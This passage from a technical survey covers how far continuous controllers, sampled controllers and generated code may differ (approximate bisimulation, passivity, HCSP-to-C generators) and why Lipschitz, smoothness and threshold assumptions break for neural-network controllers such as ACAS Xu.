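Both inequalities hold only if τ is long enough for the contraction to take effect. Pola and colleagues show this for a pendulum with friction, where β(r, t) = 6.17 e^(−2.08t) r. They choose ε = 0.25, τ = 2 seconds, Δ = 0.4 and μ = 0.00015, which gives a model with only 25 states but about 20,000 possible torques. They use this model to design a controller that alternates between two patterns of swinging, and in simulation the pendulum stays within 0.25 of the planned state at every reading. But the factor 6.17 e^(−2.08τ) falls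 below 1 only when τ is above about 0.87 seconds. For shorter periods, the theorem gives no tolerance with this β, however fine the grid.

The theorem compares a plant under held commands with a rounded version of the same plant, observed at the same moments. Both versions hold the commands, so the comparison leaves out the effect of holding them and does not show that slow sampling is good for a controller. The theorem gives a tolerance only for the step from the sampled system to a finite model. The step from the continuous loop to the sampled one still needs a bound like those above.

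The closed loop in the running example multiplies its state by 0.895 each period, so the inequality becomes 0.895 ε + Δ/2 ≤ ε, or Δ ≤ 0.21 ε. Sampling leaves 0.011 of safety margin for the finite model, so the grid spacing has to be about 0.0023, or roughly 860 grid points between −1 and 1. A system with three state variables and the same spacing would need more than 600 million grid points.

Without stability, the construction can fail. Pola and colleagues prove this for x′ = x, which is the example's plant with its controller switched off. A model with countably many states must pair at least one of them with two different states of the plant. Those two states move apart exponentially, so for every ε and every sampling period, eventually no single observation is within ε of both.

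Controller designers are the main users of these finite models. In *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010), Girard finds a controller for the finite model and then converts it into one for the original system. He also estimates how far the result is from the most permissive safe controller, or from the fastest one that reaches a target. These estimates depend on the two-way relation. Pola and colleagues point out that with a one-way relation, a designer who fails to find a controller for the finite model can conclude nothing about the original system.

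Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, gets much of this without assuming stability. He considers discrete-time systems on a bounded region and assumes only that the dynamics are locally Lipschitz. His finite model can have several successors for each state and command, enough to cover every state the real system could reach from that grid cell. The model covers the system under disturbances of size δ₁, and the system under slightly larger disturbances of size δ₂ covers the model. So if some controller meets a requirement despite disturbances of size δ₂, a search of the finite model will find one that meets it despite disturbances of size δ₁. The gap between δ₁ and δ₂ can be made arbitrarily small by using a finer grid. The result is useful for design, but it doesn't give a bound ε on the distance between the trajectories of two given loops.

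### A tolerance that varies with the state

So far ε has been the same everywhere. This is wasteful, because a tolerance of 0.2 may be harmless in open space but too large to be useful next to a wall. Coppola and colleagues study multi-resolution approximate bisimulation, in which the permitted distance depends on the states being compared. This changes only the closeness condition in the definition.

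The extra freedom matters most for systems that expand. For example, if a system's state can be any number from 1 upwards and doubles at every step, no finite constant ε works, for much the same reason as in the counterexample of Pola and colleagues. But if the tolerance is a third of the model's state, the model states 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on are enough, because each represents an interval that doubles with it.

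Coppola and colleagues prove that two conditions guarantee a finite model for any choice of positive local tolerances: trajectories that start close together stay close, and either the region lies within the basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium or every trajectory leaves the region within a bounded time. Trajectories don't have to approach each other at a uniform rate. The theorem covers deterministic discrete-time systems without external commands, which include a sampled loop with a fixed network.

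In the running example, a varying tolerance can also prove that the sampled loop never becomes negative when it starts from 1, which no constant tolerance can prove. If the tolerance is the continuous state x itself, then x is related to every y between 0 and 2x. Each period multiplies x by 0.905 and y by 0.895, so the relation is preserved and y is not negative at any reading.

Coppola and colleagues construct such relations automatically by guessing and checking in a loop. A clustering algorithm picks the model's states from sampled transitions, and a solver chooses how large a region each one should represent. A second solver then searches for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the data and reruns the first solver. If no choice of sizes works, the program splits the cell where the failure occurred, along with every cell that leads to it.

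On a linear system with two state variables, their method needed 171 model states where a uniform grid based on a Lyapunov function had used 400, and its worst tolerance was still better than the one requested. It also handled a system with a kink in its dynamics, which matters because ReLU networks have many kinks. On another linear system, however, it produced 1,431 states where an older technique based on linear approximations produced 491, although the older technique took longer. The checking step takes up most of the running time and scales poorly with the number of state variables. The solver is usually quick only with fewer than six to eight variables and polynomials of low degree. A network with thousands of units is well outside that range unless someone first replaces it with something simpler.

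### Comparing only the controllers

All the bounds so far involve the complete loop. Comparing only the continuous controller with its digital version would be convenient, because controllers often have far fewer state variables than the plants they control and so have smaller finite models.

Xu, Ozay and Gupta (2015), in *Passivity Degradation In Discrete Control Implementations*, do this using passivity, a property from the study of electrical circuits. A passive system cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Formally, it has a non-negative storage function V that increases over any interval by at most the integral of u·y, where u is the input and y is the output. Two passive systems connected in a feedback loop form a passive system.

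Two numbers measure how much passivity a system has to spare. A system has the indices ν and ρ if the inequality still holds when u·y is replaced by

u·y − ν|u|² − ρ|y|².

A positive index means an excess of passivity, and a negative one means a shortage. In a feedback loop, one component's excess can make up for the other's shortage. With no outside input, the test is whether ν₁ + ρ₂ and ν₂ + ρ₁ are both positive, where subscript 1 stands for the plant and 2 for the controller.

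Sampling lowers the indices. In the fuller analysis by Xu, Ozay and Gupta (2018), in *Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations*, the new values are

ν′ = ν − τG − τ²G²(1 + θ)|ρ| and ρ′ = ρ − |ρ|/θ.

G limits how fast the output can change for a given input, and θ is any positive number, chosen to balance the two losses. In one example, sampling with τ = 0.3 lowers ν from 0.30 to 0.22 and ρ from 0.56 to 0.51. Rounding adds a constant to the energy inequality at every step, as if the controller contained a small source of energy. Because of this constant, the proof guarantees only that the state ends up in a bounded region, not that it settles at zero, and it requires that large states always show up in the inputs and outputs. The region shrinks as the rounding becomes finer.

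The 2015 paper applies the method to a cruise control with a two-state controller. The digital controller is approximately bisimilar to the continuous one with a tolerance of 0.9 at τ = 0.3. Replacing the continuous controller with the digital one reduces the two sums in the passivity test from 0.42 and 0.32 to about 0.012 and 0.018, so the speed remains bounded, but the margin is very small.

Passivity is easier to preserve with a short sampling period, but the grid inequality, which relates the continuous controller to its finite model, requires a long one. For some controllers and tolerances, no period satisfies both conditions.

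Comparing controllers separately can also mislead. Approximate bisimulation matches each step of one controller with a step of the other under nearly the same input. But Xu and colleagues warned in 2018 that inside a loop, the two controllers can receive completely different inputs even if they start from the same state, because each one's output changes what it measures next. They treat the difference between the controllers' outputs as a bounded disturbance on the loop and require enough passivity to absorb it.

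The conclusion is therefore weaker than a tolerance between the two loops. It gives a region that contains the state, and someone would have to check it directly against the unsafe states. In return, the analysis needs only the passivity indices and a few other bounds, not an exact model, so it covers a whole family of plants. However, the formulas for ν′ and ρ′ fail for the plant in the running example, because it moves away from zero even with no input and so has no finite G.

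The controllers in both papers have internal states, such as a running total of past errors. A feedforward network's output depends only on its present input, so it has no states to match from step to step. Comparing the verified network with the deployed one therefore requires only the output error η, the largest difference between their outputs on the same input. Finding η requires no model of the plant, but the effect of η on the loop depends on how strongly the loop contracts. In the running example, an output error of η widens the contraction bound by at most η. If the loop contracted at a tenth of the rate, the same error could widen the bound by 10η.

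## How is a continuous model turned into code with a proven tolerance?

The bounds in the previous section give a tolerance for two given loops. A code generator instead starts from a tolerance ε chosen by an engineer, picks a time step small enough to meet it, and writes the program. Researchers have built such generators for Hybrid CSP in three stages. In 2016, Yan and colleagues turned continuous models into discrete models in the same language. *Automatically Generating SystemC Code from HCSP Formal Models* (2020) extended this to SystemC, a language for modelling hardware and software together, and *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) generated C code with threads. Yan, Jiao and colleagues also handled models with delays in *Synthesizing SystemC Code from Delay Hybrid CSP* (2017).

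### The language

A Hybrid CSP model consists of processes that run in parallel. Each process can assign values, test conditions, repeat steps, and send or receive values on channels. Processes share no variables and interact only through channels. When two processes communicate, whichever is ready first waits for the other.

Two further statements describe continuous motion. The statement ⟨x′ = f(x) & B⟩ makes x follow the differential equation until the condition B is false. The interrupt statement does the same, but the motion also ends as soon as one of the communications it lists happens.

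Yan and colleagues model their water tank with only two processes. In the tank process, the level follows the equation for the current valve position until the controller requests a reading. The tank process then sends the level, receives a valve position and starts again. The controller process waits one second and requests the level. It closes the valve if the level is at least 5.9, opens it if the level is at most 4.1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

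### Choosing the step

The translation replaces each differential equation with a loop that alternates between waiting h seconds and updating x. In 2016 the update was an Euler step. The later generators use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates f at four points per step:

x := x + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄),

where k₁ = f(x), k₂ = f(x + hk₁/2), k₃ = f(x + hk₂/2) and k₄ = f(x + hk₃). Over a fixed time, Euler's error is proportional to h and Runge–Kutta's to h⁴.

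The program's x differs from the model's because the numerical scheme is inexact and because the program holds x constant between updates while the model's x keeps changing. The C generator allots half of the tolerance ε to each source of error.

For the numerical half, it requires M(h) ≤ ε/2. If the running time T is a whole number of steps, the error bound is

M(h) = e^(LT) ξ + C h⁴ (e^(LT) − 1)/L,

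where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, ξ is the error at the start and C is a constant that depends on the error of a single step. For the other half, it requires Uh < ε/2, where U is an upper bound on the speed ‖f(x)‖. A model with several equations uses the largest L, C and U among them, and h has to meet both requirements.

In the running example, the continuous loop is x′ = −x from x = 1, with ε = 0.05. The speed never exceeds 1, so h must be below 25 milliseconds. For a ten-second run, the error bound would allow steps of up to 108 milliseconds (C is about 1/120 here), so the 25-millisecond limit applies. For a sixty-second run, the error bound is stricter and requires steps of at most 0.4 microseconds, because it contains the same exponential growth as the Grönwall bound. The error bound for Euler's method requires steps of at most 2.3 microseconds even for the ten-second run, although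 the method's actual error with 25-millisecond steps stays below 0.005.

Yan and colleagues avoided the time limit by assuming that every equation is globally asymptotically stable, meaning all its trajectories approach a single equilibrium. After some finite time the state is within ε of that equilibrium, so the program can set x to the equilibrium value and stop integrating. The tolerance then holds forever unless something interrupts the equation.

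They considered the assumption restrictive in theory but thought that most real applications satisfy it. However, it applies to each equation separately, so some simple systems violate it. When the controller in the running example holds its command, the plant follows x′ = x + u with u constant and diverges from its equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not apply, even though the sampled loop as a whole is stable. A car at constant speed also violates the assumption, because its position never settles.

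Even with the stability assumption, the 2016 proof does not cover a controller that runs indefinitely. It needs a known limit on the number of times each loop in the program repeats, and its error constant may grow with every repetition. The C generator does not need the stability assumption, but it limits the running time to T.

### Boundaries and interrupts

The program tests an enlarged version of B, because a small numerical error could otherwise make it stop following an equation too early. The enlarged condition accepts every state within ε of one that satisfies B. If B is x > 2, the program continues while x > 2 − ε.

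A program that makes only this test, as in 2016, stops when its state is at least ε past the point where the model stopped. The C generator adds a look-ahead, so the program continues only if its current and next states both satisfy the enlarged condition. For example, if x falls from 3 at speed 1, with ε = 0.1 and h = 0.04, the model stops at x = 2 after 1 second. The program stops at x = 1.92 after 1.08 seconds, because its next state would be 1.88.

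An interrupting communication can arrive in the middle of a step. The 2016 translation gives each end of a channel a flag that shows whether it is ready, and the program checks the flags once per step, so it can detect a communication up to h seconds late. The C generator needs no flags because its program waits up to h seconds for any of the listed communications. If one arrives after c seconds, the program updates x with a step of length c and continues with what follows that communication.

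| | Discrete HCSP (2016) | SystemC (2020) | C with threads (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scheme | Euler | Runge–Kutta | Runge–Kutta |
| Running time | No limit for an uninterrupted, globally stable equation | Limited, or unlimited under extra conditions | Limited |
| Interrupts | Flags | Flags | Timed wait with a partial step |

### Robust safety

An ordinary conditional, such as "if the level is at least 5.9, close the valve", can break the tolerance. Suppose the model's tank is at 5.91 and the program's is at 5.89. The model closes the valve and the program leaves it open. A second later the levels are 4.87 and 6.76, almost 1.9 apart. A smaller h makes such a disagreement rarer, but if the model's level falls exactly on the threshold, any numerical error, however small, can cause one.

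The theorems therefore assume that the model is robustly safe. In spite of its name, the condition has nothing to do with unsafe states. It concerns how clearly the model makes its decisions. Write ε₀ for the model's margin, to keep it apart from the tolerance ε. A process is (δ, ε₀)-robustly safe if it meets two conditions:

- **Branching.** Whenever the process reaches a conditional that depends on a continuous variable, its state is more than ε₀ away from every state that would give the opposite answer.
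- **Crossing.** Whenever an equation's condition B becomes false, at some time t, there is a later time before t + δ at which the solution, if it continued, would be well outside B. "Well outside" means that every state within ε₀ of the solution is itself more than ε₀ from every state in B.

The branching condition ensures that the model and the program take the same branch as long as their states differ by at most ε₀. The crossing condition requires the solution to travel at least 2ε₀ past the boundary. One ε₀ allows for the enlarged test and the other for the error in the program's state. Without this condition, a trajectory could touch the boundary and turn back, and the model would then move on to its next statement while the program stayed in its loop.

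The program may leave an equation late, and the theorems are less clear about how late. They state a time tolerance of h, but in the falling example above the program was 2h late. The 2016 proof allows a delay of δ + h. The 2024 proof takes δ to lie between h and 2h, which is hard to reconcile with its rule for h. Under that rule the state moves by less than ε in a time of 2h, whereas the crossing condition requires it to move at least 2ε₀ in less than δ. For a model with boundaries and deadlines, it is safer to read the time tolerance as δ + h.

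The branching condition is also easier to meet when the controller takes readings less often. Suppose a controller switches when a quantity crosses a threshold, and the quantity changes by at most c between readings. The readings just before and just after the crossing are at most c apart, so one of them lies within c/2 of the threshold, and ε₀ must be smaller than c/2. The tank's level changes by at most 1.17 per second, so with one reading per second ε₀ must be below 0.59. With ten readings per second, ε₀ would have to be below 0.06, and the generator would have to meet a correspondingly smaller ε.

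### The theorem and its proof

For a Hybrid CSP process P and a time limit T, the 2024 theorem assumes that P is (δ, ε₀)-robustly safe and that the right-hand side of every differential equation in P is Lipschitz continuous. Then for every ε with 0 < ε ≤ ε₀, there is a step h > 0 such that P and the generated C program are approximately bisimilar up to time T, with time tolerance h and value tolerance ε. The rule for computing h also needs a finite bound on how fast the variables in each equation change.

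This is a stronger aim than that of VeriPhy, a tool whose generated controllers preserve a model's safety properties but not its behaviour.

One of the proof's two parts compares P with its discretised version, one language construct at a time. In the 2016 version, a wait adds no error to the values. An assignment multiplies the existing error by at most a constant, which depends on how steep the assigned expression is. The proof for conditionals and boundaries relies on robust safety. Each construct keeps the total error proportional to h, so a small enough h brings it below ε.

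The other part shows that the discretised model and the C program are exactly bisimilar. Communication makes this difficult because a handshake is a single step in Hybrid CSP but takes two threads, a lock and four separate blocks of code in C, and other threads may run between the blocks. The proof pairs the handshake with the block in which the receiver copies the value, and pairs the other three blocks with no step.

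The proof of an exact match assumes exact arithmetic, but the generated code stores numbers as doubles, which have limited precision. The proof also assumes that calculations take no time. Each thread keeps its own clock in a variable, and the global clock is the minimum of these. When the model waits for a second, the thread adds one to its clock and pauses until the other threads have caught up. The thread never reads a hardware clock, so the time the processor spends on a calculation isn't counted.

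*HpC*, the 2025 calculus, uses the same notion of approximate bisimulation. It includes a Runge–Kutta theorem for a single equation and leaves code generation to future work.

### The water tank

In the tank of Yan and colleagues, the level d follows

d′ = Q − πr²√(2gd)

while the valve is open, and the same equation without Q while it is closed. They set Q = 2.0, r = 0.18 and g = 9.8, and started with the valve open and the level at 4.5. The level has to stay between 3.3 and 6.6. (The square root is infinitely steep at d = 0, so the equation is Lipschitz continuous only away from an empty tank, but the level never gets near zero.)

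From a simulation, they concluded that the model is robustly safe with δ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.24. The value of δ hardly matters, because the tank's equations have no boundaries and end only when the controller interrupts them. The value of ε₀ seems slightly too high. Solving the equations exactly gives readings of 5.49, 6.39, 5.31 and 4.32 in the first four seconds, and the last of these is only 0.22 above the lower threshold. The results survive the correction, because all three tolerances that they tried are smaller than 0.22:

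| ε | h | Range of the discretised level | Range proved for the original | Proves safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.41 to 6.50 | 3.21 to 6.70 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.42 to 6.47 | 3.32 to 6.57 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.43 to 6.46 | 3.38 to 6.51 | Yes |

With the coarsest setting, only the widening by ε takes the range past the limits. The exact level stays between 3.43 and 6.46.

The C generator's rule for h is stricter than the choices in the table. With a top speed of 1.17, h must be below 0.086, 0.043 and 0.021 for the three tolerances, and only the finest setting meets its limit. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't refute the result for ε = 0.1, although the later generator would have used a smaller step.

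A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only one starting state. If the level starts at 4.9 instead of 4.5, the first reading is 5.86, just short of the threshold. The valve therefore stays open, and a second later the level reaches 6.73, above the limit.

Proving safety for a range of starting levels would be awkward even with a better controller. As the starting level rises from 4.5 to 5.0, the first reading rises smoothly from 5.49 to about 5.95. Some starting level therefore gives a reading of exactly 5.9, the threshold, where the branching condition fails for every positive ε₀. An engineer would have to exclude a band of starting levels around it or handle them by another method.

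### The cruise control

The 2024 generator's main test was a cruise control that Xu, Wang and colleagues had modelled in *Unified Graphical Co-modeling, Analysis and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their model covers the vehicle, its sensors and six software threads that share one processor. One thread computes a desired acceleration every 7 milliseconds. Another checks every 5 milliseconds whether that acceleration is safe given the obstacle ahead, and overrides it if not. The model is about 970 lines of Hybrid CSP.

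The generator turned the model into 3,500 to 4,000 lines of C. An earlier translator, which works directly from the engineers' diagrams and has no such proof, had produced about 2,500.

In the test run, the driver sets a speed of 3 metres per second. After ten seconds an obstacle appears at the 35-metre mark, moving ahead at 2 metres per second, and it leaves the road ten seconds later. At 30 seconds the driver lowers the set speed. On average, the vehicle's speed in the C program differed by 0.138% from its speed in a simulation of the Hybrid CSP model and by 0.182% from its speed in the older C code.

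These figures are reassuring about the translator, but they are a weak test of the theorem because they average over one run, whereas ε bounds the largest difference in any variable at any time. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* describes the model as robustly safe but gives no values for δ, ε₀, ε or h. The margin ε₀ must be very small, because the emergency thread compares a predicted speed with a limit every 5 milliseconds, and the difference between the two can't change much in that time. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second, then when the speed crosses the limit, one of the comparisons falls within about 3 millimetres per second of it.

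The same paper concludes that the C code is safe because the model was verified, but the original proof, by Xu and colleagues, covers only a simplified model with an obstacle at a fixed position and two processes, a vehicle and an emergency controller. They listed verifying the full model as future work.

The simplified model can leave out dangerous effects. When Xu and colleagues simulated the full model with a single data bus and a latency of 3 milliseconds, the devices competed for the bus so heavily that radar readings arrived up to five seconds late, and the vehicle nearly hit the obstacle. Adding a second bus reserved for the radar solved the problem.

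The proved property also has no margin. It only guarantees that the modeled vehicle's position stays at or below the obstacle's, so a program within ε of the model could still end up as much as ε past the obstacle. An easy fix is to place the obstacle more than ε closer in the proof than it really is.

### Which gap the theorem closes

The water-tank controller in the model already reads the level once per second, and the translation leaves its process almost unchanged. The tank's process changes more, because its differential equation becomes a loop of numerical steps. The theorem therefore relates a sampled controller with a physical tank to a program that contains the same controller and a simulated tank.

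In that comparison, ε measures the error of the simulation but not the error from reading the level once per second instead of continuously, since both the model and the code read it once per second. In a real installation, an engineer would discard the simulated tank and connect the controller's channels to a sensor and a valve. The useful part of the theorem would then be the exact match between the controller's model and its C code. The cruise control is similar because its model already includes the threads' periods.

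The theorem covers the step from continuous to sampled control only if someone writes the feedback law inside the differential equation, as x′ = f(x, κ(x)). The model is then the continuous specification, and the program recomputes the command in every step of length h. Even so, the program applies its commands to a simulated plant, and a good numerical scheme hides the effect of sampling. In the running example with h = 0.1, these are the factors by which the state shrinks in each step:

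| Loop | Factor per step |
|---|---|
| Continuous specification | 0.9048 |
| Program with Runge–Kutta steps | 0.9048 |
| Program with Euler steps | 0.9000 |
| Physical plant with a held command | 0.8948 |

The Runge–Kutta program agrees with the specification to six decimal places, but it is no closer to the physical sampled loop than the specification is. It also evaluates the controller four times per step, three of them at predicted rather than measured states. A tolerance for the physical loop must come from bounds like those in the previous section, and an engineer can then add the generator's ε to it.

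The train example in *HpC* comes closer to comparing continuous and sampled behaviour directly. Its specification is an ideal train that accelerates to 40 metres per second, cruises, and brakes to a stop after 10 kilometres. The other train's controller reads its position and speed once per second, while disturbances change its acceleration by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. *HpC* proves that the two trains stay within 0.4 kilometres of each other by combining them into one system and using a barrier certificate, a function that shows that the system never enters a forbidden region, in this case all pairs of positions at least 0.4 kilometres apart. In simulation, the largest distance between the trains was about 0.205 kilometres.

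The ideal train follows a fixed speed profile and has no feedback, so the example does not compare the same controller under two kinds of timing. The tolerance is also large for a safety check. In a second scenario, the train may not enter the next section of track, and the ideal train stops exactly at the end of its own section. The proven tolerance there is 0.3 kilometres, so the relation alone does not rule out the real train running up to 300 metres into the next section.

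## Which assumptions fail when the controller is a neural network?

The bounds on sampling error and the HCSP code generators require the controller to be Lipschitz continuous. Some also require that the differential equations are smooth, that the controller never makes a decision close to a threshold, or that the closed-loop trajectories converge toward one another. An engineer can often check these properties by hand for a simple control law, but this is harder for a neural network, which may have thousands of weights set by training.

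A steering angle can vary continuously with the state, but the ACAS Xu networks score five possible advisories and the controller picks the best one, so its command jumps from one advisory to another.

| Assumption | Network with a continuous output | Network that picks the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz continuity | Holds, but the constant is hard to estimate | Fails at every switch |
| Smooth differential equation | Fails for ReLU unless the program holds the output between readings | Same |
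| Decisions clear of thresholds | Holds if the code treats ReLU as an expression | Fails for most sets of starting states |
| Incremental stability | Unknown until someone proves it | Usually fails at the switches |

### The Lipschitz constant

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large networks. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If a layer computes Wx + b, its outputs for two inputs x and y differ by W(x − y). The term b cancels, so the layer's constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. When one function follows another, their constants at worst multiply, and ReLU contributes a factor of 1. A network with n layers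 therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

This bound is too high even for the running example, u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2. The second has weights −2 and 2 and norm 2√2. The product of the norms is 4, twice the true Lipschitz constant. The constant would be 4 if both units could be active at once, but one of them is always off.

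If the loop contracts, the tolerance is proportional to L, so overestimating L has a limited effect. With τ = 0.1, the contraction bound rises from 0.21 to 0.42. The Grönwall bound has L in an exponent, so it increases more, from 1.34 to 12.4 after one second.

The C generator's rule for the step h has an exponent of the same kind. Suppose someone writes the example's network inside the differential equation and asks for ε = 0.05 over ten seconds. The largest step that the numerical error bound allows depends heavily on the constant used for the closed loop:

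| How the constant was estimated | Constant | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, for x′ = −x | 1 | 108 milliseconds |
| Plant's constant plus the network's true constant | 3 | 0.96 milliseconds |
| Plant's constant plus the layer product | 5 | 7.3 microseconds |

Each extra unit in the constant shrinks the step by a factor of roughly e^(T/4), which is about 12 here.

Larger networks can have far larger products. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, report a product of 236 for a handwritten-digit recognition network with three hidden layers of 128 units, even though its training penalised steepness. A closed loop with that constant would need a step of about 10^(−256) seconds for the same ten-second run. For a generated 30-layer network, the product was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient at the centre of the region they studied had a norm of only 0.0015.

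Better estimators account for how the layers interact. LipSDP assumes only that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1, and bounds the whole network with a single semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses it because it gives tighter bounds than the layer product. But it would not help in the running example, because its assumption allows two slopes of 1, so its bound can't be below 4.

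Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly requires working out which units can be active together. LipMIP does this for ReLU networks on a bounded region with mixed-integer optimisation, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* reports that LipMIP and LipSDP both need considerably more computation than the cruder methods. CLEVER needs less because it extrapolates statistically from the steepness observed at sampled points. Its estimates are often tight, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) they come without a formal certificate, so a safety proof can't use them.

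Xu and Sivaranjani get much of the benefit with less computation by analyzing one small ball of inputs at a time. Their program bounds the input of every unit over the ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and slope 0 if it stays negative. The program passes this information from layer to layer, so its running time grows linearly with depth. In the running example, it would find the correct constant of 2 on any interval that excludes zero, but would still return 4 on an interval around zero, where either unit may be active.

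On the 30-layer network, the estimate from the most accurate version of the method dropped sharply once the ball's radius shrank to 1/25, and approached 0.0015 on smaller balls. The true constant can't be lower than the gradient norm, so the estimate could not get much tighter.

None of these networks is a controller, and for a controller the constant must hold at every state the loop may visit. If those states form a convex region, one can cover it with small balls and take the largest local constant, because a straight line between two states passes only through balls in the cover. Covering a region takes many balls in high dimensions. The 30-layer network has five inputs, and covering a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 with balls of radius 1/25 takes at least 25⁵ of them, almost 10 million.

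The alternative is to limit the constant during training. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* does this by rescaling each weight matrix after every update:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

The norm then never exceeds the cap c, and the product of the caps bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. But caps that are too low can make the controller too weak to control the plant. The plant in the running example pushes the state away from zero with strength 1, so a network that outputs zero at zero and has a Lipschitz constant below 1 can never bring the state back.

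### Kinks in the differential equation

If the network appears in the differential equation, as in x′ = f(x, κ(x)), the equation has the network's kinks too. The error bound for the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method may then fail, because its constant C comes from the error of a single step, which shrinks like h⁵ if the equation is smooth. The theorem in *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* assumes only Lipschitz continuity, which does not guarantee that a finite C exists.

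The usual h⁵ bound on the error of one Runge–Kutta step fails for x′ = 1 + ReLU(x), whose right-hand side has a kink at x = 0. The state moves at speed 1 until it reaches zero, then accelerates. A step of h = 0.1 from x = −0.05 reaches the kink halfway through. Runge–Kutta gives 0.05083 and the exact answer is 0.05127, an error of about 0.00044. A step of the same length that starts at zero has an error of 0.000000085, roughly 5,000 times smaller. Halving h divides the smaller error by about 32, but it divides the error at the kink by only about 4 if the kink is still halfway through the step, so no constant multiple of h⁵ can bound the error there as h shrinks.

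*Bayesian ODE Solvers* (2020) tests a family of probabilistic solvers on an equation of the same form. The first-order solver appeared to converge at its predicted rate, but the higher-order solvers converged more slowly than predicted.

If a trajectory crosses only a few kinks, its total error is still proportional to h². But with thousands of units, almost every step may contain a kink, and then we can prove only an error bound proportional to h.

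Euler's method guarantees no more than that anyway, and its error bound needs only a small change. The version that Yan and colleagues use contains the largest second derivative of the solution, which does not exist when the state crosses a kink. We can replace that term using L, the Lipschitz constant of the whole right-hand side, and U, the top speed.

1. In a time s, the state moves by at most Us.
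2. The rate of change therefore differs from its value at the start of the step by at most LUs.
3. Euler's method ignores this difference. Adding it up over a step of length h gives an error of at most LUh²/2.

So LU can stand in for the second derivative, and the total error after a time T is at most

e^(LT) ξ + (hU/2)(e^(LT) − 1),

where ξ is again the error at the start. In the running example LU equals the largest second derivative, so the step of 2.3 microseconds that the original bound required for a ten-second run stays the same.

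The same reasoning gives Runge–Kutta an error bound about twice as large as Euler's. A generator would therefore need steps of about a microsecond here to produce a valid proof for a ReLU network inside the equation, although Runge–Kutta's actual error would usually be far smaller than its bound.

*Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this. A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a network, and a residual network with N layers resembles an N-step Euler approximation of it. The difference between the two models' outputs shrank like 1/N both with ReLU and with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. With ReLU, the two models' training gradients did not converge to each other, but a deployed controller does not use these gradients.

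Holding the network's output constant between readings removes the problem. The plant then follows x′ = f(x, u) with u constant, so the equation is as smooth as f. The network's kinks affect only the value of u, which the program computes once per period. But, as with the water tank, the theorem then no longer covers the step from continuous to sampled control.

### Branches and thresholds

Programmers often write ReLU as a conditional that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In an HCSP model, this conditional would violate the branching condition of robust safety, which requires a margin of ε₀ at every decision. Each hidden unit would add a threshold, and the state of a working controller is bound to come close to some of them.

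A ReLU written as a conditional violates the branching condition, but its outputs stay close. If the model has z = 0.001 and the program has z = −0.001, they take different branches and return 0.001 and 0, which are closer together than the inputs. Writing the unit as an assignment, y := max(0, z), avoids the violation if the generator accepts max as an operator, because the branching condition in HCSP applies only to conditionals. For an assignment, a Lipschitz constant is enough. The C compiler may turn max back into a comparison, but this is harmless because the discretised model and the C program match exactly at that stage.

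A controller that picks the action with the best score is different because its command does jump. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) lists the five outputs of ACAS Xu as strong or weak turns to either side and "clear of conflict". Two aircraft in almost the same position can receive different advisories and then follow diverging paths, however small h is.

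For most sets of starting states, no amount of care can keep such a controller away from its thresholds. Colour each starting state red if the controller chooses a left turn at its first reading, and blue if it chooses anything else. Suppose the set of starting states is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and contains both colours. Then:

1. The colours must meet somewhere. Some starting state has states of the other colour arbitrarily close to it, since otherwise the set would fall into two separate pieces.
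2. The plant carries nearby starting states to nearby states at the first reading, because its motion depends continuously on where it starts.
3. So at the first reading, there are states arbitrarily close to this one where the controller makes the opposite decision.
4. The branching condition therefore fails there for every positive ε₀.

The water tank had the same problem with starting levels between 4.5 and 5.0. If the plant increases the distance between two states by at most a factor of e^(Lₓτ) before the first reading, every starting state within ε₀e^(−Lₓτ) of the meeting point also fails.

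For one known starting state the condition may still hold, but someone has to check it at every reading. Xu and Sivaranjani use a formula that would help. If m is the gap between the best score and the runner-up, and L is the network's local Lipschitz constant, the choice cannot change within a distance of

r = m / (√2 L).

The factor √2 appears because the two scores can move in opposite directions. With a gap of 1 and L = 10, the choice is safe within 0.071, provided L is valid out to that distance. The formula uses Euclidean distance, whereas the HCSP theorem uses the largest difference in any one variable, so with n variables r must exceed √n ε₀. On the digit network, local constants gave a safe distance 6.14 times as large on average as the layer product did. A better estimate of L can therefore certify more decisions, but it cannot certify those on a threshold.

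A designer who only needs safety can weaken the specification near the thresholds. Wherever the network would choose a different action at some state within a distance ε, the specification permits either action, which HCSP can express as an internal choice. The code's decision then always has a match in the specification. The two-way relation fails because the code takes only one of the permitted actions, but the one-way relation is enough to show that the code is safe if the specification is safe whichever action it takes. The extra freedom may make the specification impossible to prove safe, for example if a left turn and a right turn both avoid an obstacle but alternating between them does not.

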